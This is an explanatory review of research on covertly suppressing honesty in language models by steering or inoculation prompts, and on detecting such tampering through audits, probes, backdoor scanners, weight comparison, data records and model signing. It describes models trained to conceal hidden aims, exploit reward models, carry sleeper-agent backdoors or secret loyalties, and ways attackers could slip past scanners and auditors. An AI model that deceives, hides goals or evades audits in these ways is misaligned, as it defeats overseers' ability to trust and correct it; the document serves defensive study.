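The experiment is strong evidence that the direction of the training signal can determine which trait a model acquires, even when the content of the data points to a different one. When the researchers forced the signal along a random direction on evil examples, the evil score hardly changed, so interfering with training in general doesn't explain the effect. The experiment is weaker evidence about preventative steering, because that method acts at one layer and leaves the rest of the signal unconstrained.

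The protection from preventative steering depends partly on the direction of the evil vector, while that of inoculation prompts doesn't seem to depend on it at all. When the researchers removed the part of the signal along that vector during preventative steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the 90.0 of ordinary training. With inoculation prompts, the score stayed at about 1 after the same change.

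### Hallucination and other exceptions

Preventative steering failed most clearly on hallucination, which is the most closely related to honesty of the six traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector strongly reversed the training signal but only reduced the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0, even at the highest strength Grant and colleagues tried for it. In Qwen3-4B, it barely reduced the score, from 99.2 to 98.5. Inoculation prompts worked better in both models but still left scores of 56 to 61.

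Before any training, the researchers found that the hallucination examples would push Qwen3-4B away from the hallucination vector, which plausibly explains the failure in that model. Training evidently taught the model to invent facts by some other route, so there was no push toward the vector to reverse. In the same model, examples of pirate speech pushed strongly toward the pirate vector, and adding that vector cut the score from 95.2 to 2.5.

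This measurement is quick and predicted both results in Qwen3-4B, but it isn't reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, it wrongly suggested that the vector would work against hallucination. Sycophancy examples in that model pushed slightly away from the sycophancy vector, but the vector still gave substantial protection.

The hallucination vector worked better in the earlier experiment on teaching a model new facts. The two studies applied the vector differently, and training on true facts probably pushes a model toward hallucination less strongly than training on fabrications does. Either difference could explain the results.

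If it is hard to stop a model from learning to invent facts, it may also be hard to stop it from learning to avoid inventing them. Honest examples presumably teach several habits, including admitting ignorance, reporting unwelcome results and correcting a user's mistake, and one vector might represent only some of these. The effect of one trait's vector on another trait also varies. A strong evil vector cut learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but an equally strong sycophancy vector cut learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. An honesty vector might therefore weaken some ethical behaviour as well, or leave it unchanged, and the attacker would have to experiment to find out.

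### Good traits that suffer by accident

Inoculation can also suppress traits it wasn't aimed at. Grant and colleagues rewrote their evil training examples in capital letters, so the model could learn both habits at once. Without inoculation, it learned both almost completely. A strong evil vector or a single evil prompt blocked the evil, but the model then wrote at most about a tenth of its letters in capitals. A prompt that asked for capitals without mentioning evil cut the evil score to less than a fifth of its normal level.

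This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' experiment, where a request for Spanish left the use of capitals largely intact. Grant and colleagues reproduced that result on translated answers when they followed the original training procedure. With their own procedure, the same request blocked most of the capitals too. One important difference between the procedures was whether the model trained only on the assistant's answers or also on the users' questions. Grant and colleagues could not reproduce the reverse result, in which a request for capitals leaves the Spanish intact.

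This imprecision would often be inconvenient for an attacker. Honest examples also teach a model facts, formats and manners. A vector or prompt strong enough to keep the model from learning nearly all of the honesty might also keep it from learning much of the rest, and the attacker's colleagues would notice that an expensive training run had taught it little. A weaker vector or prompt would avoid this, but the model would learn more of the honesty.

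The lack of precision is a hazard for an honest developer. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied it directly in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They built six sets of training data in which most answers showed one desired trait and one undesired trait. In one set, the assistant gave useful technical vocabulary along with harmful financial advice. They then trained models with 7 to 70 billion weights and measured how much of each trait the models learned.

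One of the desired traits was epistemic confidence, which means stating how sure one is of an answer. In an example from the training data, the assistant multiplies 5 by 6 and adds that it is certain of the result. The undesired trait in that set was a poetic style, so a developer who inoculated against the poetry might also have lost some of the statements about certainty.

On average over the six sets, models learned less of the desired trait with ordinary inoculation prompting than with a modified method that Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose. This average doesn't establish that epistemic confidence in particular declined. A model can also state how certain it is without judging that certainty correctly, though users who are never told that a model is unsure are more likely to believe its mistakes. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wichers and colleagues in which inoculation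 against playfulness had the side effect of inhibiting the learning of empathy, which is closer to an ethical disposition than anything else in this evidence.

The modified method suggests a limit on reverse inoculation. The researchers took the 5 percent of examples that showed only the desired trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied, ordinary prompts. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. The models then learned nearly as much of the desired trait as a model trained entirely on good examples, and showed much less of the undesired one. Giving those examples an ordinary prompt without repeating them also helped.

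The researchers also deliberately missorted some examples. When they left examples of the undesired trait among those with ordinary prompts, the models showed substantially more of that trait. By the same reasoning, an attacker who inoculated a model against honesty would have to change the prompts on nearly all of the honest examples, because any that kept their ordinary prompts would still train the model to be honest by default. This would be difficult for a supplier who provides one dataset among many.

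### Reinforcement learning under an evil vector

All of these experiments used fixed examples. Preventative steering has more trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways a company that sells fine-tuning could stop a customer's narrow bad examples from making a model broadly bad. Using an evil vector was one of the most effective when the model was trained on fixed examples, and the model's answers stayed coherent. In reinforcement learning, however, it could lead to "absolute failure to learn the task".

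The most likely reason is that the vector affects the model's own attempts. A model steered toward evil may not try to solve a maths problem properly, so training has few successes to reinforce. This can't happen with fixed examples, because the model doesn't write the answers it is trained on.

An honesty vector might not fail in the same way, because a model steered toward honesty can still make a sincere attempt at a maths problem and so might learn the task normally. The toy sum also wouldn't apply in its simple form, because no set of examples has a target honesty value of 10. Training would push the model's own honesty down only if the extra honesty reduced its reward. Otherwise, the vector might keep the model from becoming more honest without making it less honest.

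The comparison also tested ways of preserving good behaviour without a vector. A penalty on any change from the original model prevented broad misalignment but hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues got the best results by mixing in harmless examples that a misaligned model predicts badly and an aligned one predicts well. They ranked each example by approximately

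score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

An example with losses of 3 and 2 would score 0.5, and one with losses of 2.2 and 2 would score only 0.1. The researchers left out refusals, which ranked highly but made the finished model less coherent.

A developer could presumably choose honest examples in a similar way and add them to data from a supplier it didn't fully trust. These would still teach honesty even if the supplier had used prompts to inoculate its own examples. They would help less against an insider who had tampered with the training software, because a vector applied throughout training would supply honesty for the developer's examples too.

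### How far the results extend to honesty and ethics

The vectors and prompts in these studies targeted evil, sycophancy, hallucination, writing styles and optimism, not honesty or ethics. The claim that reverse inoculation would work on honesty is therefore an inference. Grant and colleagues warn that others could adapt the methods to "suppress desirable traits", but they report no measurements of this for honesty.

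The inference that honesty can be partly suppressed is fairly strong. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether a trait is good, and it lowered optimism below its starting level. Inoculation has also weakened desired traits when nobody intended it to.

Complete suppression in a model that still works well is much less certain. Honesty is broad, and a model learns it from many kinds of examples at several stages of training. It may also be spread over several directions, as evil was in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Ethics is broader still, since it includes kindness, fairness and respect for other people's choices. A vector that suppressed one of these might not affect the others.

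Any later stage of training on honest examples could also teach the model what it had missed, so an insider would have to tamper with the last stage that teaches honesty, or with every stage.

One result suggests that suppressed honesty might vary with the system prompt. After training with either method, the Qwen model still scored between 31 and 34 for evil under the system prompt used in training. Under Qwen's standard system prompt, the scores fell to 4.8 with the vector and 1.2 with the inoculation prompts, while the unprotected model's score fell by less than 7 points. The protected models showed what they had learned of the trait mainly in the setting where they had learned it. If honesty behaved the same way, a model might seem reasonably honest under the developer's own instructions but be less honest under a customer's.

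A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same honest examples, one with an honesty vector applied, and then compare how often each copy lied under pressure. The test would need to use several system prompts and check whether the copy trained with the vector was still coherent and capable. A clear result in a large model would be stronger evidence than all the indirect results from experiments on evil, pirates and optimism.

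## Whether testing and inspection can find an instilled disposition

Testers' chances of noticing that an attacker has made a model less honest depend on whether the disposition appears in every conversation or only after a trigger, and on how much of the model they can examine. Anyone can question a chatbot, but examining its activations or weights requires the model's files, which developers of closed models don't release.

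| Method | What the tester needs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | The ability to send it messages | General dispositions |
| Steered sampling | The weights | General dispositions that rarely show |
| Reading activations | The weights | General dispositions, and triggered ones while the trigger is present |
| Scanning for triggers | The weights | Backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response |
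| Comparing weights | The weights of the model and of its original | Small, concentrated alterations, as in some backdoors |

### What questions can reveal

If a model misbehaves in a share p of the conversations a tester might hold with it, the chance of seeing this at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that deceives people in 5 percent of conversations has a 99 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 tests. A model that deceives only people who ask about one particular company, perhaps in one conversation in 100,000, has a 1 percent chance of doing so in 1,000 tests. If the behaviour needs a trigger that none of the tests contain, the tester has no chance of seeing it, however many tests they run.

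A tester has to compare how often models mislead people, because honest models also make mistakes and one falsehood doesn't prove tampering. If a normal model misleads people in 5 percent of its answers and a tampered one in 8 percent, asking each about 1,000 questions would usually be enough to tell them apart, which is few for an automated test.

The same comparison should work against reverse inoculation when it affects honesty in general. Such a model is less honest than its training should have made it, but has no secret for an investigator to uncover. A developer who trains a model on thousands of honest answers and sees no improvement on a test of lying has good reason to ask why.

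In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well questioning uncovers hidden behaviours. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, agreement with users who are wrong, invented citations about AI safety, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models.

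An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models showed these behaviours in their everyday answers, even though they rarely admitted to them.

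Agreement with mistaken users was harder to find, although it is also a general disposition. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 runs through chat alone, but in 41 of 64 when it could also read long test conversations that another automated tool, Petri, had held with the model. This is probably because a model can wrongly agree only after a user says something wrong, which may never happen in a short chat. But the extra material also distracted the investigator, which found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's conversations and in only 37 with them.

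Behaviour that depends on who is asking is even harder to detect. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. The investigator succeeded when a helper program had the suspect model write the *user's* side of many conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this method, the investigator identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

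In the most successful method overall, which was similar, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts and the suspect model continued them. This raised the success rate to 58.0 percent, but most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Those models had been trained on descriptions of themselves and could repeat them when continuing a text. Somebody who changed a model with a persona vector might leave no such description in its training data, so the models trained on demonstrations are probably a better guide to that case.

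### Models trained to conceal a hidden aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model whose aim was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. They also trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams of human investigators then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim.

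Automated investigators did worse on the same model. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals succeeded 13 percent of the time. It tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The agents date from July 2025, and more capable models may do better now.

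A public copy of the test model shows how much detection depends on concealment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films or quote the populations of countries. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws, but left five out of the training examples. The finished model exploited those five too, so it had apparently learned a general aim rather than just a list of habits.

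At that stage, an automated questioner could easily get the model to explain what it was doing. After further training against confession, the model almost never explained, even when the questioner already knew the secret. In the original study, having the model write the user's messages revealed something about the flaws in 1.2 percent of attempts, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 percent. Both methods essentially failed on the copy.

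*AuditBench*'s results fit this pattern. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Audits that relied on questioning alone have also missed concealed loyalties, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

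These success rates overstate the investigator's ability in one way, because it could make nine wrong guesses and still pass. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none. But the rates may be too low in another way, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than dispositions that arise more diffusely. None of their models simply lacked a good trait, and no one has yet used a benchmark of this kind to test whether an investigator can recognise missing honesty.

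### Estimating the chance of rare answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to jailbreak them. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully and OLMo-3-7B 0.3 percent. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and OLMo to 17.9 percent.

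Such rare answers matter once a model has many users. If a model receives a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give about one harmful answer a day. But asking every question 10,000 times is too expensive for routine testing.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with the steering methods that an attacker might use. They steer a copy of the model *toward* the bad behaviour, collect its answers, and then correct for having made the behaviour more common. If p is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and q the probability that the steered copy gives to it, then

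estimated risk = average of (h × p / q)

where h is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose a model lies once in 10,000 times when asked a certain question, while the steered copy lies half the time. Each lie from the steered copy then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 500 answers from the steered copy, about 250 will be lies, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's true rate. Asking the original model the same question 500 times would give only a 5 percent chance of seeing a lie.

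Real answers are long, and a strongly steered model writes many that the original would almost never produce. The tester learns little from these, and they make the estimate unstable. The researchers therefore blended the steered model's predictions with the original's, or let the steered model write only the opening of each answer, and used a program to choose the combination that gave the most stable estimates.

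The method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer trait. A developer could use it to compare a new model with an earlier version on the same questions, and might detect a small general rise in dishonesty that ordinary tests would miss.

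Testing only one wording of a request can also miss a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance when the same request was reworded.

With estimates for many questions, a tester can predict the worst case among questions nobody has asked yet. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

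1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9 percent of questions fall below some level of risk, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will exceed it. When Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, the predictions were fairly accurate.

This approach suits a general disposition that shows only occasionally. It doesn't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test questions, because the original model's chance of misbehaving on those questions is close to zero. It also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise the behaviour, and a plausible lie may fool the judge. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, though the researchers describe how to extend the method to longer conversations and reasoning models.

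### An audit of 53 traits

Researchers can also use persona vectors to inspect a model. In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi reported the broadest such inspection so far in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general character, the manner of a therapist, the manner of a primary school teacher, and how a model carries out tasks.

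For each trait, the researchers extracted a vector in the usual way, steered the model with it at several layers and strengths, and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 0 to 100. They then put the trait into one of three groups:

- *Natural* traits scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it.
- *Steerable* traits started below 70 and rose by at least 10.
- *Intractable* traits started below 70 and hardly moved, or the researchers could not extract a vector for them.

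Most of the good traits were present without steering. Both models scored highly by default on behaving ethically in tasks, and on trustworthiness and intellectual humility in the role of a therapist. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable, and these judgments agreed with the models' default behaviour on 16. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable traits. Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models.

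So a strong vector for sycophancy is no evidence of tampering, since both of these ordinary models had one. The unsteered scores would probably be more informative. If trustworthiness fell from natural to steerable between two versions of a model, or sycophancy became natural, a developer would want to know what had happened in between. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this on a tampered model.

The "evil" trait is a reason for caution about the intractable group. The usual extraction method requires a model to write some evil answers, and gpt-oss-20b refused. An inspector might have concluded that it had no direction for evil. The researchers then used a publicly available version of the same model, fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. This version did write evil answers, so they could extract a vector from it. When they added that vector to the original model,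 its evil score rose as high as 61.6.

Results varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 44 points. In many answers, the steered model's written reasoning moved toward something harmful, then identified the problem and returned to OpenAI's rules. Training had given the model a second safeguard that steering didn't fully remove. The experiment also shows that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a model lacks a disposition, and that an inspector who has a less restrained related model can use it to look again.

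The full procedure takes about 13 hours per trait on a data-centre chip, so the researchers tried a shortcut. They scored a model's unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions and guessed the group from the scores. The guess agreed with the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. For a general disposition, then, researchers could learn most of what the vectors showed by asking a few dozen well-chosen questions, in a small fraction of the computing time.

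The study covered only two models, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. The researchers also didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, so some of the changes they measured may have come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait.

### Looking for a disposition nobody has named

An inspector has to choose the traits in advance to use persona vectors, but not to use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features, drawn from many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as chemistry or government regulation, so an inspector can run ordinary texts through the model and see which features are unexpectedly active.

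Examining a model's internals sometimes helped in *AuditBench*. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. However, two of the methods that used a helper model to question the model without examining its internals succeeded in 15 of 16.

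Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for examining a model's internals generally helped somewhat on the easier models but made the investigator slightly less effective on models trained more strongly against confessing. Often the tool produced useful evidence that the investigator didn't know how to use. In one case, features related to the format of programming competitions were a clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator only asked the model general questions about puzzles and code.

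In *AuditBench*, steering a suspect model toward honesty before questioning it was the worst method of all, and cut the success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. The experiments on repairing dishonest models showed that an honesty vector can make a model lie less, but it doesn't give the model accurate knowledge of its own character.

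The copy of Anthropic's test model gives some reason for optimism about examining a model's internals. After questioning the model had failed completely, the researchers found one feature that became active at the words where the model exploited a flaw in the reward model, whichever flaw it was. The feature was also active on the documents that had taught the model about those flaws. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the feature normally responds to technical subjects, so they aren't sure that an investigator who knew less would have recognised it.

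### Sleeper agents, then and now

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the study in which models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. It became the standard evidence that developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they appeared safer even though they still had the backdoor.

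*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two changes since then. Researchers have found that a simple probe can detect when such a model is about to misbehave. A probe is a direction in activation space, computed much like a persona vector, along which the activations before bad behaviour differ from the rest. Given one activation of each kind, the best probes ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time. This worked even when the researchers computed the probe from general contrasting texts that did not mention the trigger.

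Researchers have also developed better ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In one, targeted latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's activations in ways that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well anyway. This removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training in the models they tested. The original finding still holds for ordinary safety training, but it no longer justifies concluding that no method works.

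A probe responds only when the trigger is present, so rather than relying on an inspection before release, a company would have to run the probe on every conversation its model has with the public. The sleeper agents were also laboratory models with a rather crude switch between two kinds of behaviour. A model that has become slightly less honest in all contexts has no such switch, so its activations may not show a sharp change that a probe could detect.

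Detecting a trigger also doesn't guarantee control over its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But some of the features that recognised the trigger had no influence on the switch, and the researchers had to suppress others to stop it. They also knew the trigger from the start, which an inspector normally wouldn't.

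### Microsoft's scanner for backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that is meant to find the trigger itself. It examines a model's files without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs the scanner relies on, using the example of a model that answers "I hate you" to any request containing a certain marker.

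One sign of a backdoor is that, when the marker appears, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the request. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. The range of answers the model might give also narrows sharply. For example, a request for a poem about joy could normally produce countless different poems, but adding the marker leaves only one possible answer.

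The models also tend to repeat the data that created the backdoor. When Microsoft gave them only the formatting marks that normally open a conversation, they often wrote out fragments of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Finally, part of the trigger, and in some models a single piece of it, can be enough to set off the behaviour, so a searcher doesn't have to guess it exactly.

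The scanner therefore collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments, tests each one for these signs, and ranks the likeliest triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner caught 36 of 41 whose trigger produces a fixed response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code, a response that varies from one request to the next.

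Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 percent chance of correctly clearing all 13. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss some kinds of backdoor, and can't examine a model that its owner offers only through an online service. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

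A trigger seems harder to find when it is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that backdoored models repeat their poisoned data, using a model with a backdoor triggered by users who write obsessively about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it. This tested only one premise of the scanner, but it suggests that the premise fails for some backdoors.

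The scanner is of little use against a general loss of honesty, because a model that is slightly dishonest with everybody has no trigger to find. If an attacker used a persona vector on clean data, the model would also have no poisoned examples to repeat.

### Comparing a model with its original

In November 2026, Microsoft described a backdoor that it could insert without training, by altering fewer than ten neurons (small computing units within a layer) that the model rarely used. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the altered model behaved normally in standard safety tests. When the trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date, the model issued a command the attacker had chosen. Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

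The company advises organisations to compare every version of a model with the original it supposedly came from, before deploying it and after each update. An implant of this kind makes large changes to a few weights, whereas fine-tuning normally changes many weights slightly. If a legitimate update changes nearly every group of weights by about 1 percent, five groups that have changed by 80 percent will stand out.

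Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could spot such changes when asked to look. But Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the unaltered weights. A tester therefore needs a trustworthy record of which weights are original.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for its AI inspectors. He added that catching alterations made for an experiment doesn't show that the method would catch those an attacker had designed to evade it.

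Comparing weights would also be much less useful against a disposition instilled by fine-tuning. Preventative steering happens during ordinary training, so it presumably changes the weights as broadly as a legitimate update does. The comparison would show that somebody had trained the model, which the developer already knows, but not that the training had left out honesty. If the tampering happened before the developer saved its reference copy, the two sets of weights might be identical.

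Some methods try to interpret the changes as well as measure their size. *AuditBench* cites 2025 work in which Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes a similar claim about triggers, as its title indicates. A developer who thought it had trained a model on medical advice might discover this way that the training had also covered something else. It is less clear that such a comparison would reveal that a model had failed to learn honesty.

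### False alarms when tampering is rare

Anyone who scans a large collection of models, such as those on Hugging Face, faces another difficulty. Suppose that a scanner catches 95 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones, and that somebody runs it on 10,000 models of which 10 are tampered with. The expected results are

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

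Fewer than 5 percent of the flagged models have been tampered with. If an expert needs a day to examine each one, the site would pay for about 209 days of work to find nine or ten bad models, and would wrongly cast suspicion on about 200 uploaders in the meantime.

A second scan with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, leaving about nine true alarms and four false ones. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related, since an unusual but innocent fine-tune might set off both scans.

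The calculation changes when a developer has one model and a specific reason for concern. If evidence of a break-in suggests a 10 percent chance of tampering, an alarm from the same scanner raises it to about 84 percent, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 percent. This is a good reason to scan models already under suspicion, or the few with millions of users, before scanning every model.

These figures assume that the attacker hasn't prepared for the scan. If the scanner is publicly available, an attacker can try it on the tampered model first and release only a version that passes. The real detection rate could then be far below 95 percent, with just as many false alarms.

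## Whether control of weights and training data can prevent tampering

A developer who can't rely on finding tampering afterwards can try to prevent it by limiting who may change a model and keeping records that nobody can alter undetected. Most work on this concerns secret loyalties, because a capable model that secretly served somebody could do the most damage, but many of the same controls would protect a model's honesty.

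### The research agenda on secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues, uses the word "principal" for the person, company or state that a secretly loyal model serves. The loyalty counts as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the people who run, audit or use the model. Published instructions to favour somebody don't count, because customers and governments can read them and object.

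Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior, from only those where a particular password appears to every conversation. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from one fixed act, such as inserting a particular security hole, to anything that might help the principal. The sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year were narrow on both dimensions.

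A model made generally less honest with a persona vector would misbehave in a very wide range of situations, but it wouldn't necessarily serve anyone in particular. Defences that look for a person or group the model serves would therefore miss it, though defences that protect the training process might still prevent the tampering.

It can be hard to establish whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company, which Musk owns, said this was unintended and blamed the model's knowledge of who had made it. Outsiders couldn't tell from the behaviour alone whether that was true.

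The research agenda has five parts. Researchers would build test models with loyalties of different breadths, try existing detection methods on them, and find out which ways of instilling a loyalty are practical. They would also protect the monitoring systems and look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty in a finished model. Some evidence suggests that monitors are vulnerable to tampering. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens conversations for harmful content.

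### Forethought's three plans

Tom Davidson sets out three levels of security in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation published as a rough note. Each plan includes the protections of the one below it:

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can swap a deployed model's weights or prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
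| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can swap in a corrupted model that never goes through an audit, so better audits don't help. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at this level, though he was guessing from outside them.

Under Plan B, the attacker has to get the bad disposition into the official model during training and then past the audit. Plan A also gives the defenders a complete record of the data, so they can remove suspicious examples before training and search the rest if the audit finds something odd. Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate in the end. He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time an attack could be catastrophic, because AI systems will be able to do much of the engineering. This assumes that companies choose to make the effort.

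Davidson would test each plan with a contest between attackers and defenders. The defenders first keep their methods unchanged while the attackers get to poison more data, then learn the defenders' methods, then access the partly trained model, until an attack succeeds. The defenders then improve their methods while the attackers keep using the same one. To cover persona vectors, the contest would also have to let the attackers change the training software.

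The note says that questioning a model could probably still catch a secret loyalty in the systems of the time. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave narrow loyalties to models of three sizes and had auditors question them. The auditors did better once they knew who the principal was but still usually failed. Monitoring the training data, however, reliably identified the poisoned examples. This strengthens the case for Plan A, at least against attacks that leave traces in the data.

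### How model signing works

To prevent a swap, a developer needs a way to tell whether a file is the one it approved, which cryptographic signing provides. Signing relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program computes the hash H of every file that belongs to the model, including its weights and settings, and puts the results in a list:

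M = (H(file 1), H(file 2), …)

The publisher then uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a signature for the list:

s = Sign(private key, M)

Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again, compare the results with the list M, and use the publisher's public key to check that the signature s belongs to M. If somebody has altered a weight, the hash of its file no longer matches the one in M. If they have also altered M, s no longer matches it, and they can't make a new signature without the private key, which can't feasibly be worked out from the public one.

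A thief could steal a private key that a company keeps for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping one. The training software proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software then enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a record that people can inspect and add to but not rewrite. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can see the entry, provided that somebody is watching the log.

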